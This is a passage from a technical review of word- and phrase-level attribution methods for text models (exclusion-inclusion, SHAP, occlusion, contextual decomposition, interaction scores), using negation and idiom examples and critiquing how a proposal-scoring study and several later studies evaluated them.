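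### Which scores add up

Suppose the review continues with "but", and masking now applies to all three words. "But" has no effect alone or with only one of the other words. When all three are present, it softens the criticism by 6 points. The full review scores 41 and the fully masked version still scores 50, so the difference to explain is −9 points.

| Method | "not good" | "but" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
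| Removal effects | −9 | +6 | −3 |
| Word Shapley values, summed within the phrase | −11 | +2 | −9 |
| Shapley values with "not good" as one player | −12 | +3 | −9 |

The removal effects add up to −3 because they include the shared 6 points twice, once for each part of the text. EI would report −22.0% for "not good" and +14.6% for "but" (if its first stage masked nothing), and both figures would include the same 6 points. In general, when a text is cut into separate phrases, the removal effects include each dividend once for every phrase that contains at least one of its words.

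Deng and colleagues give an example with larger overlaps. A scene classifier adds 3 points to its "study room" score if a picture contains a book, and 2 more if it contains a book, a desk and a lamp, so a picture with all three scores 5. Removing the book lowers the score by 5 points, and removing the desk or the lamp lowers it by 2 each, for a total of 9. The Shapley values for the book, desk and lamp are 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔, which add up to 5. Deng and colleagues treat the double counting as a fault in an attribution method. It is a fault if the scores are meant to divide up the output, but each removal effect still correctly measures how much the score would drop if that one object were missing.

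Shapley values for phrases also sum to the prediction minus the baseline, provided that one calculation covers the whole text. *groupShapley* (2021) does this by applying the Shapley formula to groups of inputs. Grouping also reduces computation, since a 50-word text has about 10¹⁵ masked versions, but only 32 if the words are grouped into five phrases. The scores may not add up if an analyst merges one phrase at a time and then combines the results. For example, if four words share a dividend of 6, and two of them are in each of two phrases, merging only one phrase leaves three players, so that phrase gets 6/3 = 2 points. Merging only the other phrase also gives it 2 points, so the two scores total 4 instead of 6. Merging both phrases in the same calculation gives each of them 3 points.

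Counting dividends in full can also favour the wrong phrase. Kępczyński and Skibski describe a game in which players A and B together produce one unit and players C and D together produce another. Both Shapley scores assign one unit to the pair A and B and one unit to the pair A and C. Kępczyński and Skibski consider this a flaw, because removing A and C destroys two units while removing A and B destroys only one.

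For text, the same arithmetic can make removal misleading. Suppose a review contains "not good, hardly fun", each negation lowers the score by 10 points, and no word has any other effect. Removing "not good" changes the score by 10 points, but removing the fragment "good, hardly" breaks both negations and changes it by 20. EI scores every run of words, so it would rank the fragment above "not good" and "hardly fun", the phrases a reader would recognise. All three runs would have equal Shapley scores, which is better but still doesn't distinguish the phrases from the fragment.

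### Does SHAP miss context?

The Shapley formula works for any model and distributes every interaction in full among the inputs. KernelSHAP fits a linear, additive formula, but it fits that formula to the original model's outputs, which include the effects of all interactions. Two statements in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens et al., 2024) are therefore incorrect if taken literally: that Shapley values "do not account for interacting effects" when inputs combine non-linearly, and that the Shapley decomposition assumes inputs are approximately linear.

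Two models can handle word interactions differently and still get the same SHAP scores. Compare the review model with a second model that follows the additive formula exactly, scoring 50 with neither word, 53.5 with "good", 31.5 with "not" and 35 with both. The second model doesn't account for negation, since "good" adds 3.5 points whether or not "not" is present. In the review model, "good" adds 20 points without "not" and subtracts 13 with it. SHAP gives both models +3.5 for "good" and −18.5 for "not". Some loss of information is unavoidable, since SHAP reduces about a million outputs for a 20-word text to 20 numbers.

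SHAP uses context to compute its scores, but a reader can't recover that context from them, so the claim that SHAP misses context is partly true. It is also true in a narrower sense. Someone deciding whether to delete "good" needs its removal effect of −13, but SHAP averages that figure with the effect of "good" in a text that nobody submitted. Readers who treat word values as if they applied to the actual text risk making mistakes because of this averaging, not because SHAP leaves out the neighbouring words.

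A phrase score alone does not restore the lost information. EI's underlying figure for "not good" is −15 for both models, although only one of them handles negation. Comparing EI's scores for the phrase and its words shows the difference. In the first model, the removal effects of "good" and "not" are −13 and −35, and subtracting the phrase's −15 from their sum gives −33, the interaction. In the second model, they are +3.5 and −18.5, and the same subtraction gives zero. In a longer text, the result also includes any larger interactions that involve both words. EI does not perform this subtraction, so the reader has to do it. Interaction indices, which extend the Shapley value to pairs and larger sets of words, measure such effects directly, while Owen values divide the output within a chosen grouping of the words.

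## What did the direct comparison of exclusion-inclusion and SHAP find?

The proposal-scoring paper appears to contain the only published direct comparison of EI and SHAP. When both methods explained the same type of neural network, EI's phrases agreed with experts' highlights 85% of the time and SHAP's words 78% of the time. Maji and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra context in phrases. The test is weak evidence for that explanation because it measured agreement with people rather than faithfulness to the model, and because EI may have had advantages over SHAP unrelated to phrases.

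### The models behind the comparison

Each text in the data answered a question in a state's request for proposals, and the shortest had about 900 words. Agencies use different marking scales, so the team converted every score to a common range.

The team trained two types of model. The first was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its input was word counts, so it had almost no information about word order. The second was a Bi-LSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), which processes the words in sequence, both forwards and backwards. Some versions of each model also received auxiliary features, such as the number of words, the number of figures, the subject area and a list of 300 numbers summarising the whole document.

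| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 14 |
| Random forest with auxiliary features | 12.3 |
| Bi-LSTM with attention (learned weights on the words) | 8.7 |
| Bi-LSTM with attention and auxiliary features | 8.0 |
| The same, with word vectors from the language model BERT | 7.4 |

The paper doesn't give the error from guessing the average score for every proposal, so it is hard to tell how much the best network had learned. If most proposals scored between 70 and 85, for example, that guess would be off by less than 7.4 points on average.

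The auxiliary features also complicate the explanations. If EI masks a phrase but the word count and document summary aren't recalculated, the network still receives some information about the phrase, and the phrase's score leaves out whatever it contributed through those features. Maji and colleagues don't specify whether they recalculated the features after masking, or which of the three Bi-LSTMs they explained.

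In the published example of random forest terms ranked by SHAP value, the enablers include "shelter", "death" and "learn", and the disablers include "housing", "transportation" and "knowledgeable". A bid writer could do very little with this list. Leaving housing out of a Medicaid proposal would be a mistake, and the list doesn't show what was wrong with the passage about it. This is a good practical argument for showing phrases, regardless of the experts' ratings.

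Even in this paper, SHAP wasn't confined to single words. The listed terms include "social determinant" and "social support", so the forest's inputs evidently included some two-word terms, and SHAP scored each as a unit.

### What Phrase Quality measures

To compare the methods, Maji and colleagues asked subject-matter experts to highlight words and phrases in 100 documents. The experts chose both enablers and disablers that were likely to help them write better answers. The team calculated how closely each method's output agreed with the highlights in each document, and called this measure Phrase Quality.

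| Model | Method | Phrase Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SHAP | 0.73 |
| Bi-LSTM | SHAP | 0.78 |
| Bi-LSTM | EI | 0.85 |

Phrase Quality measures plausibility. The experts marked what they thought would make a better proposal, which may differ from what moved the network's prediction. Suppose the network had learned to add points whenever a proposal named a particular state, because bids there happened to score well. A faithful method would label the state's name an enabler, but no expert would highlight it, so the method's Phrase Quality would fall even though the attribution was correct.

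High agreement with human highlights can therefore mean that the explanation is accurate and the model is sensible, or that the explanation leaves out the model's odd behavior. Delaunay's single-word results, described earlier, show that a method can agree better with human highlights and still do worse on faithfulness tests.

The definition of Phrase Quality is also incomplete. The paper doesn't make clear whether agreement is a share of the method's phrases or of the experts' phrases, whether a partial overlap counted as agreement, or whether a phrase had to have the right sign. If the experts highlight 20 phrases and a method returns 10 of those and no others, the agreement is 100% as a share of the method's phrases but 50% as a share of the experts'.

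The rule for partial overlaps could matter a great deal, because longer highlights are more likely to touch something an expert marked. Suppose experts highlight one three-word phrase in every 15 words, evenly spaced, and a method highlights runs of words completely at random:

| Length of each random highlight | Chance of overlapping an expert's phrase | Average share of its words that experts chose |
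|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 20% | 20% |
| 3 words | 33% | 20% |
| 10 words | 80% | 20% |

The method uses no information about the text in any of these rows. If any overlap counts as agreement, it still reaches 80% by highlighting ten words at a time, which is about the maximum length that Maji and colleagues report for EI's phrases in 5,000-word texts. Counting individual words removes the advantage of highlighting longer phrases. Requiring exact matches would also favour phrases, because a single word can never match "reduced emergency visits".

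*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) addresses the length problem by comparing single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans (runs of tokens) with random selections that have as many tokens as the top span pairs have on average. In one of its tests, on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model judges whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither, both kinds of pairs agreed better with human annotations than single tokens did. This gives some support for looking beyond single words.

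The scoring rule strongly affected the result of the same test. For a BERT model, the best agreement for span pairs was 78.26% when measured by individual tokens, but 57.40% when measured by pairings. This 21-point drop is three times the gap between EI and SHAP in the proposal study. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same framework and tests faithfulness separately from agreement with human annotation.

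### Where the seven points could come from

Maji and colleagues report no margin of error, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between 0.78 and 0.85 is due to chance. That depends on how much the gap varied across the 100 documents. If its standard deviation was 0.2, the standard error of the average gap is 0.02, and a gap of 0.07 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If the standard deviation was 0.5, the standard error is 0.05, and chance could reasonably explain the gap.

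Differences between experts could add to the uncertainty. The paper doesn't report the number of experts, how often they agreed, or whether they had already seen either method's output. If one person marked all 100 documents, adding more documents would not average out that person's preferences. If two experts agreed on only 80% of phrases, a method's 85% agreement with one of them would be hard to interpret.

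Changing the model affected Phrase Quality almost as much as changing the method did. SHAP scored 0.73 on the random forest and 0.78 on the Bi-LSTM. The Bi-LSTM was much more accurate, so it may have relied more on the passages that experts consider important, which would raise any reasonably faithful method's agreement with the experts. Because the score seems to depend at least partly on the model, 0.73 is a poor baseline for EI, and the only useful comparison is between the two methods on the Bi-LSTM.

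EI may also have used information that SHAP did not have, because EI's first stage relies on the true scores, which here came from human evaluators. Suppose a proposal's true score is 60, the network predicts 70, and a stock phrase about "innovative solutions" contributed 8 of those points. Removing the phrase brings the prediction closer to the true score, so EI masks the phrase and never reports it. SHAP would report it as an enabler. If an expert considered the phrase empty and left it unmarked, SHAP would agree less with the expert, even though it had correctly identified a phrase that raised the prediction.

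This filter could have raised EI's Phrase Quality even if EI had scored only single words. All the documents came from past bids with known scores, so the first stage could run on every one.

A few more runs on the same network would have distinguished between these explanations. Running EI on single words only would have shown how much the phrases add. Running it without its first stage would have shown the effect of the true scores. Adding up SHAP values over the phrases EI selected would have shown whether EI's scoring rule adds anything when both methods use the same units. Maji and colleagues report none of these runs, so their result supports a preference for EI as a whole over SHAP's word scores in this one setting, but doesn't show which part of EI the experts liked.

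### Negation may have been missing from the text

The comparison probably provides little evidence about how either method handles negation. Before training the models, Maji and colleagues removed stop words, very common words that many text-processing systems discard. They don't name the list they used, but the standard English lists in the widely used software libraries NLTK and scikit-learn both include "no" and "not".

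With either list, "did not reduce emergency visits" and "did reduce emergency visits" can become the same input, and no attribution method could then show how the network handles the difference. The paper's sample page contains a real example. It describes a health-plan member's outcome as "No ER visits since engagement with PCP", meaning no emergency-room visits since the member began seeing a primary care provider. If the team's list included "no", this success looked much like a failure in the text the network received.

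Removing stop words also changes what counts as a phrase. Words separated by several others in the proposal can become adjacent in the processed text, and EI then scores them as a phrase that does not appear in the original.

The study can still be useful for its original purpose, since a proposal's vocabulary may well predict its score. But supporting a claim about context in general requires texts that still contain the small words on which context often depends. The next section covers tests on trained sentiment models, which are more informative about negation.

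### The demonstrations in the EI paper

The paper that introduced EI makes no comparison with SHAP. It applies EI to five film-review sentences and one school essay, using LSTM networks with three layers. Its figures show phrases in green or red but don't give their EI scores, and the paper reports no accuracy for either network.

The five sentences come from SST-2, a collection of film-review excerpts that people have labelled positive or negative. In "a bad movie that happened to good actors", EI counts "bad movie" towards a negative review and "good actors" towards a positive one. For "a fun ride", it counts the whole sentence towards the positive class. These results are sensible, but most attribution methods would probably do as well on such easy sentences.

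The network misclassified one positive review as negative. The review begins by denying that the film has any art, then calls it "a good yarn" and recommends it. Maji and colleagues suggest that the opening phrase overrode the praise that followed. EI is well suited to testing this, because masking the opening and running the network again would show whether the prediction became positive. The paper doesn't report that result, so a reader can't tell whether the opening changed the prediction or only made the network more confident in it.

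The essay comes from ASAP, a collection used to test automatic essay scoring. The paper uses about 7,000 essays from the collection. In this essay, a student argues that computers benefit society, partly because typing improves hand-eye coordination. EI marked descriptive phrases as raising the predicted grade and spelling mistakes as lowering it. It also marked "hand-eye coordination" as lowering the grade after the student had used the phrase several times.

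The repeated phrase is the best of these examples. The same words received different signs in different places, which a single list of good and bad words could not show. But word-level removal and SHAP also score each occurrence separately, so this isn't an advantage of scoring phrases.

The reason given for the spelling result is that misspelled words are often missing from the network's vocabulary. This is plausible, and correcting the spelling and rescoring the essay would have tested it. Masking a misspelled word is a different edit because it removes the word's meaning as well as the mistake.

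The abstract also describes EI as "robust to outliers" and concludes that EI captures only the essential parts of the input. The paper contains no experiment on outliers and doesn't define the term, which could mean unusual essays, extreme grades or strange words within an ordinary essay. A simple test would be to insert an irrelevant sentence into many essays and measure how much the scores of the other phrases changed. EI would have no special protection against such changes, because if the irrelevant sentence strongly affects the model's output, the EI scores will change too.

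Both papers appeared at IEEE conferences in 2021, but as of December 2026, no other research group appears to have published work that replicates the comparison or applies EI.

### Other comparisons of words and phrases

A small experiment on financial news gives better evidence that removing whole phrases can improve agreement with people. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) trains a simple classifier on a language model's internal representations. To explain a prediction, the method deletes part of a sentence and measures how far the sentence moves relative to the boundary between the classes. The experiment applied this method separately to single words and to whole grammatical units, which were identified by software that analyses sentence structure.

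Two annotators labelled the positive and negative parts of 30 sentences. The developers then calculated the rank correlation between the first annotator's labels and the model's scores. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.31 for words and 0.66 for phrases.

This experiment avoids several weaknesses of the proposal study. The classifier and the scoring rule stayed the same, and the method didn't use the true labels to filter the phrases. The explanation offered for the result is that deleting one word often leaves a broken sentence, and the classifier's response to the broken grammar adds noise to the word's score. Deleting a complete grammatical unit causes less damage. This explanation has little to do with context in EI's sense. EI masks every run of words, including fragments, so it would reduce this noise only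 for the runs that happen to be complete units.

The result is tentative. The annotators were also the developers, and they declined to discuss the phrase scores in detail because phrases were hard to label. Deleting a phrase sometimes left a sentence that made no sense or was no longer about the original topic. Phrases can also contain other phrases, so one strongly positive word could raise both the human and the model scores of several phrases at once, which may partly explain the 0.66.

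More recently, *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) looked at how to choose the phrases. It introduced a tool that lets users divide a text into segments of any size and then estimates a Shapley value for each segment with KernelSHAP. In their example, GPT-4o-mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences identified the right part of the text but didn't show whether the model had used the crucial facts. The user then separated out "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", and both received high scores. The explanation's score on a removal-based test of fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

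Ten people created explanations with the tool. Four others, all with training in machine learning, then compared these with the output of two automatic methods, PartitionSHAP and MExGen. PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP library, groups the words automatically. MExGen starts with large units such as paragraphs and divides only those with the highest scores. For each text, the judges chose the explanation that best informed them about the model's reasoning and whether it was correct.

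| Source of the segments | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| A person using the tool | 64% |
| MExGen | 28% |
| PartitionSHAP | 8% |

Four judges with ten texts each could make at most 40 choices, so the percentages are rough. The study also had no single-word condition. Its results suggest that readers care where a phrase begins and ends. Boyle and colleagues think the automatic methods did worse because they produced word groups that people found unnatural. EI has the same weakness, since it chooses phrase boundaries by changes in the output rather than by grammar.

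### How people read highlighted text

Even an accurate score can mislead if the display distorts it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed people sentences with words shaded by their supposed importance to a model, and asked them to rate the importance of one word in each sentence to the model from 1 to 7. The shading already showed the answer, so ideally nothing else about the word would affect the rating.

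They ran three studies:

| Participants | Texts | Source of the shading |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 English review sentences | random |
| 25 | 150 German sentences, for fact-checking | random |
| 60 | 150 English review sentences | integrated gradients, an attribution method |

The researchers shaded words at random to break the usual link between a word's meaning and its score, so they could separate the effect of the colour from the effects of the word itself. They analysed the ratings with a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and for people who habitually gave high or low ratings.

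In the first study, colour had by far the largest effect, so people broadly understood the display. But word length also affected ratings in all three studies. In English with random shading, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. They probably rose because longer words get larger blocks of colour. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings in both studies with random shading, and a word's position in its sentence affected ratings only in German.

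People also let their own views of words affect how they read the model's explanation. In the first study, strongly positive and strongly negative words received higher ratings than neutral words with the same shading, although the third study did not confirm this. Someone reading a review might therefore see "good" as more important than its SHAP value of +3.5 justifies. One participant, asked about "it" in a sentence ending "took care of it", objected that the word meant nothing outside the phrase, but gave it the maximum rating of 7 because of its colour.

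The third study also tried two other displays. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, presumably because every bar had the same width, but left most of the other distortions. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted errors removed a gradual drift in ratings over the session, but produced a new distortion related to word length.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) then examined whether the shading of one word changes how people read the next. The researchers used the same rating question with 150 sentences from Wikipedia, and analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random shading and 36 who saw SHAP values from a fact-checking model. They used grammar and word statistics to separate neighbours that form a phrase, such as "New" and "York", from neighbours that are merely adjacent.

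With random shading, a strongly shaded word could make the next word in the same phrase seem more important, but a word seemed less important beside a darker word outside its phrase. When the shading showed SHAP values, only the word to the right, within the same phrase, had a statistically significant effect, and it could raise or lower the rating depending on the shading of the rated word. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the SHAP values of neighbouring words are related to each other, whereas the random values were not.

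So readers don't interpret word scores separately, even when the display presents them that way. This gives some support to phrase highlights, because with a single score for "New York", one half can't distort how readers see the other. But neither study showed participants phrase scores. If a longer word seems more important because it has more colour, a ten-word phrase might too. It's hard to predict how large that effect would be, because ratings fell for very long English words.

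The experts in the proposal study may have avoided these distortions if they marked clean copies of the documents. Bid writers who use the finished system would still face them, because it shows EI's results as green and red passages in the text. A bar or number beside each phrase might be safer for these writers than colour alone.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports a study of explanations for an AI system that detects fake reviews. The vast majority of participants rated word highlighting negatively, though a few valued it as a quick guide. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant", and several wanted selective highlighting combined with a written explanation. The study compared highlighted words with explanations in sentences, not with highlighted phrases, so the complaints may apply equally to phrases.

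## How do the methods handle negation and idioms in trained models?

A DistilBERT sentiment model (DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT) correctly classifies "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive. The model depends on the double negative, since masking "never" turns its score from positive to negative. Attribution methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which looks odd because "fails" is usually negative in a review. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use this example in *SPEX* to argue that word scores miss interactions. Their algorithm searches for sets of words that act together, and it reports "never fails" as a pair.

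The word scores are easy to misread, but they aren't wrong. Suppose that a score above zero means a favourable review, and that masking applies only to "never" and "fails". These invented scores fit the behaviour that Kang and colleagues describe:

| Words left unmasked | Model's score |
|---|---|
| neither | 1 |
| "fails" | −3 |
| "never" | −1 |
| "never" and "fails" | 4 |

"Fails" lowers the score by 4 when "never" is masked and raises it by 5 when "never" is present, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.5. The Shapley value of "never" is +2.5, and the two values correctly add up to the score's rise from 1 to 4. The value for "fails" is positive only because it includes half of the +9 interaction between the two words, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise.

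EI's scores for the single words would look just as odd. The removal effects are +7 points for "never", +5 for "fails" and +3 for "never fails". EI does score the phrase, but would rank it below either word, and its early-stopping search would report "never" without "fails" for the same reason that it splits "not good".

No published test of negation or idioms appears to include EI. Some tests include a text version of occlusion, which matches EI's second stage except for the percentage, so occlusion's results are the best available guide to how EI would perform on a classifier.

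### Sampling and occlusion

Someone who wants to know how a model treats "fails" in general needs to see its effect without "never" beside it. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, designed a method for this called sampling and occlusion. It scores a phrase in four steps:

1. Keep the phrase and remove the ten words nearest to it.
2. Use a language model to fill the gaps with other plausible words.
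3. Run the classifier on the new sentence with the phrase in place, run it again with padding instead of the phrase, and record the difference.
4. Repeat this for 20 sets of replacement words and average the differences.

In symbols, with s for the classifier's score and c₁ to c₂₀ for the sampled surroundings:

score of P = (1/20) × Σ [ s(P in cₖ) − s(padding in cₖ) ]

Most phrases appear too rarely in the training texts to provide 20 real contexts, so Jin and colleagues trained the language model on those texts and sampled contexts from it instead.

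EI keeps the writer's original context. This matters for "good" in the earlier "not good" review. Suppose the language model fills the gap before "good" 20 times and produces "not" twice. If "good" adds 20 points after any other word and subtracts 13 after "not", its average effect is (18 × 20 − 2 × 13) / 20 = +16.7. When the method scores "not good" as a phrase, it keeps both words and changes only the words around them.

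| Part of the text | Removal effect (EI, in points) | Sampling and occlusion | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | −13 | +16.7 | +3.5 |
| "not good" | −15 | −15 | −15 |

The middle column matches how a person would describe the phrase, as a positive word inside a negative expression. But the removal effect measures what deleting "good" would do, which the middle column does not. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe the model's average behaviour, and they use that average behaviour to explain individual predictions.

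SHAP also averages over contexts, but it creates them by masking words, whereas sampling and occlusion replaces words with other words. Jin and colleagues got much worse results when they padded the surrounding words instead of replacing them.

The method needs 40 predictions per phrase, so scoring all 210 runs of words in a 20-word review would take 8,400 predictions, compared with 210 for EI's second stage. Jin and colleagues reduced the number by scoring only the phrases in each sentence's parse tree, which divides the sentence into nested grammatical units.

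### Contextual decomposition

Earlier phrase methods worked inside the network. Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs in 2018. It splits every internal value into a part β from the phrase and a part γ that involves the other words, and carries both through to the output. The effects of β and γ are hard to separate where a non-linear function σ mixes them, so the method averages the change that β makes with γ present and with γ absent. This amounts to a Shapley value with two players.

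Jin and colleagues object that the phrase's score still depends on the rest of the sentence. Suppose a function leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and its input is the sum of the phrase's contribution, β, and the rest of the sentence's contribution, γ. If β is 3 and γ is 2, the phrase's share of the output is 3, but if γ is −2, its share falls to 2. Whether this is a fault depends on what the scores are for, since EI's scores depend on the rest of the sentence by design.

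A 2019 successor, agglomerative contextual decomposition, extended the idea to other kinds of network and built a hierarchy by merging words into larger and larger phrases. Both methods need access to the network's internal values, while EI and the sampling-and-occlusion method need only its outputs.

### Agreement with human phrase ratings

Jin and colleagues compared these methods on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of the SST-2 film reviews. The treebank includes human sentiment ratings for whole sentences and for the phrases in each parse tree. They trained their classifiers without the phrase ratings, then measured how well each method's phrase scores correlated with those ratings.

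| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Contextual decomposition with sampled contexts | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GradSHAP (estimates SHAP values from gradients) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Running the model on the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Sampling and occlusion clearly outperforms the other methods on BERT, but on the LSTM it does no better than running the model on the phrase alone, which takes a single prediction.

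The important comparison for EI is between occlusion, which resembles it, and GradSHAP, a relative of SHAP. GradSHAP agreed better with the human ratings on both networks, with a correlation 0.19 higher on BERT and 0.05 higher on the LSTM. In the proposal study, however, EI agreed better with experts than SHAP did. EI's own correlation could differ somewhat from occlusion's, because EI uses probabilities instead of raw scores and divides by the output.

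I don't think this result counts heavily against EI, because the ratings favour methods that ignore context. The treebank gives each phrase one rating, regardless of the sentence it came from, so "good" is rated positive even in a sentence that says "not good". Occlusion gives "good" a negative score there, which accurately reflects the model's behaviour but lowers the method's correlation with the ratings. The sampling and occlusion method averages out the effect of "not", which the ratings effectively leave out too.

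Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank explanations of BERT's predictions by how much each would make them trust the model. Participants ranked the sampling and occlusion method significantly higher than GradSHAP and agglomerative contextual decomposition. Again, this is evidence only that people find the explanations plausible.

These tests are now mainly of historical interest, because they used a small LSTM and an early version of BERT. Later methods mostly build on Shapley values. HEDGE (2020), for example, repeatedly splits a text where the interaction between its parts is weakest, and the SHAP library's automatic word grouping is based on it.

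### Negation and idioms as interactions

Another approach is to give the interaction a score of its own. Tsai and colleagues tried this on a BERT classifier that read the first two sentences of film reviews and was right 82% of the time. Their Faith-Shap method fits a formula with a number for each word and a further number for each pair of words. For a review that begins "I have Never forgot this movie", it produced these scores, in units of the predicted probability of a positive review:

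| Part of the text | Faith-Shap score |
|---|---|
| "Never" | −0.163 |
| "forgot" | −0.254 |
| The pair, beyond its separate words | +0.818 |

This is the "never fails" pattern, measured in a trained model. If each word received half of the pair's score, as it would under Shapley values, "Never" would have about +0.25 and "forgot" about +0.16, before counting any other interactions. A display of single words would then show both as positive.

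Idioms behave differently from negations. In a review whose writer was "completely blown away", the pair "blown away" scored +0.293 and "blown" scored +0.146, while the score for "away" was not among the 15 largest. The interaction has the same sign as the stronger word. Splitting it between the two words would make both positive, which fairly reflects the phrase, so word scores are less likely to mislead about this idiom than about a negation.

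The exact sizes of the scores are uncertain. Tsai and colleagues estimated them from 4,000 masked versions of each text, and for several pairs the paper gives two different estimates, though their signs always agree. The estimates for "blown away" are close, at 0.283 and 0.293, but those for "only good", from a hostile review, are −0.375 and −0.243.

Interactions can also show why two models disagree. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to DistilBERT and to a simpler convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words. DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the convolutional network as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction that offset the negative effect of "bad". In the convolutional network, the main interactions were negative, such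 as those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". A faithful method should explain the two models differently, even though most readers will think the second explanation is wrong.

Integrated Hessians builds on integrated gradients, which moves gradually from a blank input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way. Integrated Hessians applies the same procedure to each word's score to find how much of it depends on every other word. In a review containing "painfully funny", it gave the two words a large positive interaction, although "painfully" had a negative score. It also gave positive interactions to negative adjectives describing the same film, because each additional one has less effect than the one before.

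Integrated Hessians did less well on the reviews that Tsai and colleagues used. "Never forgot" was missing from its 15 largest interactions for one review, and "blown away" came seventh for another, below several entries containing a full stop. All three Shapley-based interaction methods in the same comparison ranked each phrase first among pairs. A few appealing examples are therefore weak evidence that an interaction method will find negation reliably.

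*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence on idioms. The researchers measured interactions between pairs of tokens in Wikipedia text, using BERT and GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI. Tokens close together interact more anyway, so they compared pairs at the same distance from each other and from the word the model was predicting.

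Interactions were stronger than average inside fixed expressions in both models. They were strongest in true idioms such as "close call", where the words lose their usual meanings, and weaker in common literal combinations such as "near miss". This suggests that the models treat idioms partly as units, not just as words that often occur together. The measure gives only the size of an interaction, so it can't show whether an idiom raised or lowered a particular score.

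The same study's results on grammar are much less secure. In GPT-2, words closer together in the sentence's grammatical structure interacted slightly more, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.09 (negative because interaction falls as grammatical distance grows). These correlations are very weak, although the paper calls them strong. In BERT, the correlations had mixed signs. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, a 2024 preprint of the study by Singhvi and colleagues, reported the opposite contrast, with BERT relying more on grammar than GPT-2. The preprint used passages of up to 50 tokens and the published version used 20, so the result may depend on the set-up.

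EI would keep the interaction between an idiom's words intact if it masked the whole idiom. The results on idioms support masking them as units, but they don't show that EI's search would find where an idiom begins and ends.

### Negation in next-word prediction

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, tested negation in models that predict the next word. Their method arranges a sentence's words in a tree, usually with the main verb at the top and the words that depend on it below. It scores each word using only masked versions of the sentence that keep every word on the levels above the lowest unmasked word. A word's score therefore leaves out its interactions with words further down the tree, and, unlike in SHAP, the scores don't add up to the change in the output.

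The test ran the language model Mistral 7B on 267 pairs of short sentences, such as "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a". In 90 pairs, the model predicted the same next token for both sentences, such as "super" for the "mom" pair. Amara and colleagues reasoned that a good explanation should rank the shared words similarly when the predictions match and less similarly when they differ. SyntaxShap showed this contrast more clearly than a sampled version of SHAP, leave-one-out and two other methods.

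Amara and colleagues then examined 22 sentences in which the model seemed to ignore the negation, for example by completing "A father is not a" with "father". SyntaxShap ranked the negating word as the most important in more than 80% of these cases, although they had expected it to have a low score. They conclude that the model's reasoning differs from what people expect.

A simpler possibility is that a word can strongly affect a prediction even when the prediction doesn't fit the word's meaning. If Mistral 7B would have completed "A father is a" with "man", then "not" changed the prediction, and its high score is correct. This may be common, since removing the negation changed the prediction in 177 of the 267 pairs. Running the 22 sentences without their negations would help settle the question.

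Amara and colleagues also kept the half of the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probabilities of the model's ten likeliest next tokens moved. These are the results on the negation sentences, where lower is better:

| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.594 | 0.239 |
| Sampled SHAP | 0.684 | 0.251 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.273 |
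| SyntaxShap, giving more weight to words high in the tree | 0.449 | 0.259 |

Leave-one-out and SHAP were both much better than random on GPT-2 and both worse than random on Mistral 7B. It's hard to believe that either method is so good on one model and useless on the other, so the test may be partly at fault. Leave-one-out did slightly better than SHAP on both models, so there is no sign that averaging over contexts, as SHAP does, helps with negation. Leave-one-out matches EI's scores for single words except for the percentage, but the experiment included no phrases.

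### Tests with a planted answer

To test faithfulness without relying on human ratings, researchers can train a model to follow a rule they have chosen and then check whether an attribution method finds the words in the rule. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with three rules for two-class text classification:

- **Single token.** One of two special tokens appears in the text and determines the class.
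- **Token in context.** The special token determines the class only if a second special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both special tokens appear, and whichever comes first determines the class.

The last two rules resemble negation because no single token is enough to decide the class. Ordinary reviews contain similar patterns, such as the rating "3 out of 10", where the "3" means little without the other words. Sentiment models can learn to rely on such ratings.

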